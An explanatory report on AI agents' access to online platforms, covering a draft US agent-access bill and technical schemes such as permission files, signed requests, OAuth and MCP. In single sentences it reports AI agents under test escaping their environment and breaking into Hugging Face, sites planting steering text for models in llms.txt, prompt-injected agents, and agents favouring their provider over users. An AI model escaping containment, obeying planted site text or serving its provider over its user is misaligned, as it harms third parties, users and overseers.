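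The change would limit Amazon's grounds for blocking Muse. Amazon could still object to how Meta stored customers' credentials, but it would have to connect the objection to a published standard. It couldn't refuse a registered agent just because Meta hadn't asked for permission.

Platforms may also set reasonable limits on how often agents send requests, and charge agents that exceed them. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks one product's price thousands of times an hour. Any fee must be roughly proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and a provider can ask the FTC to review it. These fee rules address price more directly than EU payment law or the WhatsApp order does.

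The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. At the 2025 maximum of $53,088 per violation, a platform that unlawfully blocked 10,000 users' agents could in theory owe $531 million. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft doesn't give them a right to sue.

### A separate door

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts on the platform as the user. The bill is written for agents that use a separate entry point, where the platform can recognise them, apply security rules and withdraw their access.

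This would give operators the identification they want, but it wouldn't change the legal position of most of today's web agents. An agent such as Comet wouldn't gain a right to use the ordinary pages, and a platform could cite the new interface as a reason to ban such agents from its console. The draft also preserves "any other privacy or security provision of Federal law", which could include the CFAA. A browser agent would still depend on the August ruling about who accesses the platform, and its user would still be bound by the terms of service.

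Goodman compares the bill with the 1968 *Carterfone* decision, in which the US telecoms regulator made phone companies let customers attach other firms' devices to the network. The comparison supports browser control at least as well as it supports a separate interface, since customers attached their devices to the line they already used. But what happened next favours Warner's approach. AT&T made customers rent a protective device from it, and the regulator eventually replaced that requirement with a system for registering safe equipment, which let customers choose their own phones without the phone company deciding which ones were safe.

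The bill could compromise by adding a fallback like PSD2's. If a platform's agent interface were missing or broken, a registered agent could identify itself and use the ordinary pages until the interface worked. Without such a rule, a platform that builds a bad interface loses little until the FTC acts.

### Objections to the bill

Goodman doubts that anyone can yet build what the bill requires. A log can record that an agent bought a particular pair of shoes, but AI models' explanations of their choices aren't reliable. An agent may pick a worse product to benefit its provider or because it misjudged what its user wanted, and an observer may be unable to tell which. This is a strong objection to the loyalty duty in shopping. It matters less for the small press, because anyone can check whether an agent uploaded the right file to the right title.

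Goodman also worries about giving the FTC control of registration after the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. An administration could use registration to favour friendly companies. Independent certifiers would only partly reduce that risk, because the FTC decides which certifiers to recognise and which providers to remove.

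The bill also has no rule on who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than expected. The loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the booking site or the agent's provider. The draft only tells federal agencies to form a working group on harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or honest mistakes. This is a large gap compared with PSD2, which settled the main question of refunds before opening the interface.

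Security is the operators' best objection. Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI reported that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Warner cited the incident in support of the wider package of AI bills. Davis Wright Tremaine sees the incident as a reason for the bill's security rules, but also asks how far compulsory access would give attackers another way in. An interface that can reject unregistered software and record each request should be easier to defend than a console used by many unidentified agents, but it would also give attackers a strong incentive to take over a registered agent.

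### Could the small press use it?

The press might not qualify even if the bill became law. The draft doesn't make clear whether the 50 million customers that define a large platform are those of the particular product or of the company that provides it. Amazon's store easily meets the threshold on either reading. Kindle Direct Publishing, as a separate product, almost certainly has far fewer than 50 million authors in the United States. Congress could settle this by counting a publishing console as part of the store it supplies. Otherwise the Act would help people who buy books on a large platform but not those who publish them there.

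It's also unclear whether a business can appoint an agent. The right belongs to "each end user", but the clause's heading describes it as an individual's right, and Warner's explanation of the draft also refers to individuals. But *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) refers to customers as "individuals or businesses". A self-published author would have a safer claim than a press that had formed a company.

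If the press did qualify, it could hire a registered agent or run its own software. But the draft treats a user who operates an agent for themselves as a provider, so a publisher with a 50-line upload script would have to register with the FTC, as OpenAI would. The FTC could let providers register by certifying their own compliance. An exemption for people who automate only their own accounts would remove a requirement that protects almost nobody, provided the platform could still check whose account the script was using.

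The draft bill would give an agent no more access than its user has, so a weekly limit on new titles would still apply to the press.

For now the press has no such right. The Senate record lists Warner as the bill's only sponsor, and the bill went to committee without a vote on its merits. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it lapses, and a senator would have to introduce it again.

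## Which technical arrangements could replace automation of human pages?

Unless a law like Warner's passes, agents have an alternative to the human page only where the platform chooses to build one. A podcast host that wanted to admit agents would have to tell them what they may do, identify whose agents they are, check what each podcaster has authorised, and provide a more dependable interface than on-screen buttons. Engineers have proposed or built separate tools for each of these tasks, and a platform can adopt one without the others.

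### A file of permissions

Marro and colleagues propose a file called agent-permissions.json, which would cover actions on a page much as robots.txt covers fetching it. A site puts the file at a standard address and can link to a different version from any page that needs its own rules. The file has four parts, of which the first two are compulsory:

- *metadata* gives the version, date and author
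- *resource_rules* control what an agent may do with particular parts of a page
- *action_guidelines* describe broader behaviour in ordinary language, such as a ban on messaging other users
- *api* links to any official interface that does the same job

Each resource rule names an action, the part of the page it applies to, and whether an agent may take it. The site can add conditions, such as a limit on frequency or a person's approval. A podcast host might write these rules for its console:

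| Action | Part of the page | Allowed? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a form | Draft episode | Yes | At most ten an hour |
| Click | "Publish" button | Yes | A person must approve |
| Submit a form | Payment details | No | |

The agent's harness checks these rules before it passes a command to the browser. If a podcaster has 25 drafts to enter, the harness submits ten, waits until the hour is up, and finishes a little over two hours after it started. Before each publication, it waits for the podcaster's approval. If the model tries to submit new payment details, the harness blocks the request before it reaches the platform. The harness can't enforce the guidelines this way because it can only give them to the model, which may misread them.

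The host has to choose carefully which actions to count toward the limit. If it allowed ten actions of any kind an hour, and each draft took seven, the same 25 drafts would take 175 actions and more than 17 hours.

The platform can't tell from its own file whether an agent obeyed it. It can't distinguish approved clicks from unapproved ones, and two agents in one account might each submit ten drafts an hour. The platform should therefore enforce important limits on its servers and use the file to warn honest agents about them. Marro and colleagues deliberately left enforcement out of the design so that a small site can publish the file without building anything else.

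A site's defences can also contradict its stated rules. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested how about 4,700 of the most popular sites treated fetchers, programs that load a page when a user asks an AI assistant about it, in October 2026. Sites whose robots.txt didn't exclude the fetcher accounted for 88% of the refusals, and 62% of the sites that did exclude a fetcher served it anyway. A permissions file would have the same problem unless the security company filtering the site's traffic followed it too.

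The same study found that 17% of popular domains publish llms.txt, another voluntary file, which helps AI models find their way around a site. So a simple file can spread without a law requiring it. But about 70 sites used theirs to tell models how to describe the site, or which of its pages or products to favour. A site could misuse the guidelines in a permissions file in the same way, so Marro and colleagues advise agents to treat them as untrusted text.

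### Signed requests

Instead of relying on user-agent strings, a platform can ask agents to sign their requests. Web Bot Auth is a method for doing this, described by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. It works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates two linked keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the address.
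3. The platform fetches the public key from that address and keeps a copy for later requests.
4. The platform uses the public key to check the signature, and rejects it if it has expired.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. If the platform knows that the address belongs to OpenAI, it can conclude that the request came from OpenAI's agent. The signature doesn't show that the podcaster asked for the episode, that the podcaster owns the audio, or that the upload is harmless. Meunier and Major leave authorisation and delegation out of the method.

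The signature must cover the platform's domain, but it may not cover the action. If it covers only the domain, anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the same platform until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. The signer can also cover the page, the type of request and a digest of the content, and a publishing platform should require all three before accepting an upload.

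*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity, so a signature doesn't prove that an AI model took part. This matters little to a podcast host, which has the same reasons to accept or reject an episode either way.

When software cannot prove its identity, some sites refuse it because of the name it gives. Chen, Chen and Karray visited each site with the same software, changing only that name. Of the sites that served the software when it called itself Chrome, 21% refused it under the name of OpenAI's fetcher, 5.7% under the name of an unknown research bot, and 0.5% under the name Firefox. The earlier test of merchants by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues lacked this comparison, so it could not show that the name caused the refusals.

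The researchers then used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that sites had blocked their imitation from loading. The real fetcher loaded 77% of them and declined to load another 14%, while sites blocked only 2%. Sites could verify it by its published range of network addresses, not by a signature, and it may have differed from the imitation in other ways, so the result supports verifiable identity in general more than Web Bot Auth in particular. Signatures could bring the same benefit to small providers, for whom dedicated addresses are expensive.

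Signing requests with Web Bot Auth is easiest for hosted agents, because the provider can keep the secret key on its own servers. It is hardest for local agents, which are also the ones operators have most trouble recognising. If every copy of a local agent contained the key, a user could extract it and sign anything. The provider could sign each request remotely instead, but this would slow the agent down and might reveal to the provider which pages the user visits.

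### A right to upload but not to change payment details

OAuth is the system behind many of the "Connect" buttons that let one service use an account on another. With OAuth, a podcaster could authorise an agent to upload episodes and nothing else:

1. The podcaster clicks "Connect" in the agent's app. The app opens the podcast host's login page and requests permission to upload.
2. The podcaster logs in there, so the agent's provider never receives the password. The host displays the request, and the podcaster approves it.
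3. The host issues an access token, a string of characters that might work for an hour, and a second token that the provider can exchange for new ones.
4. The agent sends the access token with the episode. The host checks that the token is current and covers uploads, then accepts the file.
5. If the agent tries to change the payment details, the host refuses because the token doesn't cover them.
6. To end the arrangement, the podcaster removes the agent from a list of connected apps, and the host stops issuing new tokens. The last access token may work until its hour is up, unless the host checks for cancellations at every request.

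Step 5 is the main advantage over a permissions file, because the host itself enforces the limit. Even an agent compromised by prompt injection can't redirect the podcaster's income. An API key like Transistor's, which has all its owner's permissions, doesn't provide this protection. YouTube's API already separates permission to upload videos from permission to manage the whole account.

An agent with permission to upload can still upload the wrong file. Two extensions to OAuth can make tokens more precise. One, from 2020, allows a token to identify both the user and the party acting for them. Another, from 2023, lets an app request narrower permission, such as to upload one episode to one show. Even with both, the host can't tell what the podcaster asked the agent to do.

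Bandara and colleagues suggest that agents state in each request who they are, whom they represent and what their purpose is. On its own, this is only the agent's claim. An OAuth token is stronger evidence because the platform issues it after the user approves the agent's access.

OAuth requires operators to run a server that issues tokens, keep records of the apps that use them and handle cancellations, which Marro and colleagues consider too much work for most small sites. It also does little for an agent in an ordinary console, because the agent uses the podcaster's login cookie instead of a token.

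### Functions instead of buttons

An authorised agent still needs a way to send instructions to the platform. With a traditional API, a programmer or a model usually has to study the documentation first. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives servers a standard way to describe their functions to a model. A podcast host's MCP server might offer a tool called "schedule episode" and list the information it needs, such as the show, audio file, title and time. The model fills in these values, and the server carries out the request, often through the platform's API.

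WebMCP brings the same idea to a web page, which offers the tools itself, either through JavaScript or through labels that the developer adds to an existing form. The browser translates the tools into MCP's format for the agent (Brosset, 2026, *WebMCP updates clarifications and next steps*). When the agent calls "schedule episode", the page fills in and submits its own form while the podcaster watches, and it can ask for confirmation first. The agent no longer has to find the date field or guess its format.

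MCP Playground, a developers' blog, points out that an MCP server can work overnight without a browser, whereas a WebMCP tool exists only while somebody has the page open. Chrome for Developers (2026) describes WebMCP as mainly for local browsing with a person involved. An agency that schedules 50 shows at night would therefore prefer an MCP server, while WebMCP would be enough for a podcaster who publishes once a week.

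Neither helps if the operator leaves out the function a user needs. Bechard and colleagues tested MCP servers on the same 729 business tasks they used to compare browsers with APIs. With MCP, the four models completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, compared with 69% to 80% in the browser. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how much depended on the server:

| Platform | Tools on the MCP server | Success with MCP | Success in the browser |
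|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 11.5% | 72.4% |
| GitLab | 81 | 45.2% | 82.9% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 55.6% | 61.8% |

In one task, the agent had to order an iPad. It found the product, but the server had no tool for placing orders, so the agent opened a support ticket instead and failed the task. ERPNext's seven tools did better because they could create, read, change or delete almost any kind of record. But such tools can also change payment details, so a platform that offers them needs to limit access with OAuth permissions or something similar.

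MCP's lower cost per attempt is misleading because so many attempts failed. Dividing each model's average cost by its success rate gives the cost of a completed task. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that was about $1.55 with MCP, $4.56 in the browser and $0.77 through the API. For GPT-5.4, MCP and the browser both cost about $0.59, while the API cost $0.26. The researchers used free open-source MCP servers without improving them, so an operator that carefully built its own could get much better results.

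When the tools covered the tasks, agents did better through MCP than through the browser. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* used four simulated shops whose MCP servers could search, fill a cart and check out. Agents completed 62% of tasks through MCP and 57% through the pages. Using MCP instead of the pages also cut the average cost from $0.52 to $0.27 and the average time from 291 seconds to 62. The advantage was larger for filling carts and checking out, where agents had an F1 score of 0.92 through MCP and 0.77 through the pages. These were 2025 models, so the savings in time and money will probably last longer than the lead in accuracy.

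Google says that WebMCP makes agents more reliable, but its documentation gives no measurements. *webMCP* (2025) describes a separate prototype with the same name, which cut the text the model had to process in shopping tasks by 79% with almost no loss of quality. The paper roughly estimates that a site would need 15 to 30 minutes of work for a simple form and 8 to 16 hours for a complete checkout. An upload form would probably fall between the two, which would be little work for a large platform.

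### Why shops opened first

Shops have had a stronger commercial reason than publishing platforms to build routes for agents, because they earn money as soon as an agent completes a purchase. The Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol standardise how an agent checks out with a merchant. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds signed records of what the shopper authorised and of the cart's contents, and the merchant signs the checkout it offers.

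These records could help in a dispute, but as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues note, they don't show that the signed cart matched what the person asked for. They also exist only where a merchant has adopted the protocol. Commercial interest can also fade. In March 2026, one large AI assistant scaled back purchases inside its chat and sent shoppers to merchants' own checkouts.

A podcast host also gains when a customer uploads an episode, but the customer would probably have uploaded it by hand anyway. The host therefore has less to gain from an agent interface than a shop that might lose a sale to a competitor.

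### What is in use

| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Official APIs and OAuth | Wide use, though many APIs leave out functions that the console has |
| MCP | Wide use among AI companies and software makers |
| Checkout protocols | In use at the merchants that have adopted them |
| Web Bot Auth | Draft standard; a few agents sign requests |
| WebMCP | Draft specification on trial in Chrome |
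| agent-permissions.json | Proposal with sample software |

Web Bot Auth is further along than its draft status suggests. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has taken up the draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only one of the 30 agents it examined, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Google has since begun signing requests too, and published instructions for websites on 4 May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. But Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that the company signs only some requests and that sites should keep checking network addresses as well.

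A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web Bot Auth* (2026), would let a provider publish its agent's purpose and expected request rate. A platform could compare these statements with what the agent does.

WebMCP is at an earlier stage. Google released a preview on 10 February 2026, according to the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, which warned that the design could become effectively permanent once enough developers had built on it. A public trial in Chrome 149, announced on 19 May in PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last* (2026), lets websites sign up to test the tools with real visitors.

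*WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that the trial runs through Chrome 156 and that Google has already changed how pages register their tools, which made most tutorials out of date. Microsoft's *WebMCP* gave 17 November 2026 as the end date for a similar trial in Edge. A platform could reasonably experiment with WebMCP now, but creators can't yet expect to find it in a console.

### Admission is still the operator's choice

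Except in the few areas where the law requires operators to offer an interface, all these arrangements depend on the operator's willingness to support them. A podcaster's agent can sign every request and follow every published rule, but it can't call an upload function that Spotify for Creators doesn't offer.

Operators can also refuse an agent more easily when it declares itself. In Chen, Chen and Karray's main test, 61% of the refusals of software using AI names disappeared when the same software identified itself as Chrome.

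Operators could encourage agents to identify themselves by offering benefits to those that do. A podcast host might give identified agents an upload tool or a higher limit on drafts, and leave unidentified software with the ordinary console.

A separate interface for agents also lets an operator treat them differently without the agents' users noticing. Chen, Chen and Karray found a major news publisher that gave AI visitors a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which people using browsers never received. A shop could likewise hide its cheapest option from agents. The risk is smaller when agents publish content for their users, since the podcaster, for example, can open the console and check that the right episode is there.

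### What would paid access change?

Payment could give site operators a reason to admit agents that they now refuse. The web's designers reserved error code 402 for "payment required" in 1992, but websites hardly used it. Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl has revived the code to let a site state a price when a crawler that Cloudflare recognises requests a page. If the crawler's operator agrees, Cloudflare handles the payment. In Chen, Chen and Karray's survey, 3.9% of the refusals of requests made under AI names were requests for payment.

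Pay per Crawl charges for reading pages, so it doesn't govern what an agent may do in an account. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a protocol that would cover both consent and compensation. Bandara and colleagues object to charging for every request and argue that an agent should owe whatever its user would owe, so a subscriber's agent could read an article without paying again. On this view, a podcaster who already pays for hosting shouldn't pay extra for an agent that uploads one episode a week, but a platform could fairly charge for an agent that creates much more work than its user would.

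The price an operator can charge for an API depends partly on how well it can keep agents out of the console. In Bechard and colleagues' tests, using an API instead of a browser saved $2.73 per task with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only $0.24 with GPT-5.4. If savings were similar on a platform that charged 50 cents per upload, the Claude user would gain by paying, but the GPT-5.4 user would do better to keep automating the page. If the platform could block all automation of the page, the GPT-5.4 user would otherwise have to do the work by hand, which cost $2 per listing in the earlier example, so the platform could charge up to about $1.80. Cheaper browser agents would push API prices down.

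A platform that charges agents for access would still need a quota to limit spam. If The Ops Desk's figures for slow-selling Kindle titles are even roughly right, a 50-cent charge wouldn't stop anyone from uploading hundreds of them, and a charge high enough to stop that would also hurt the small press with 40 ebooks.
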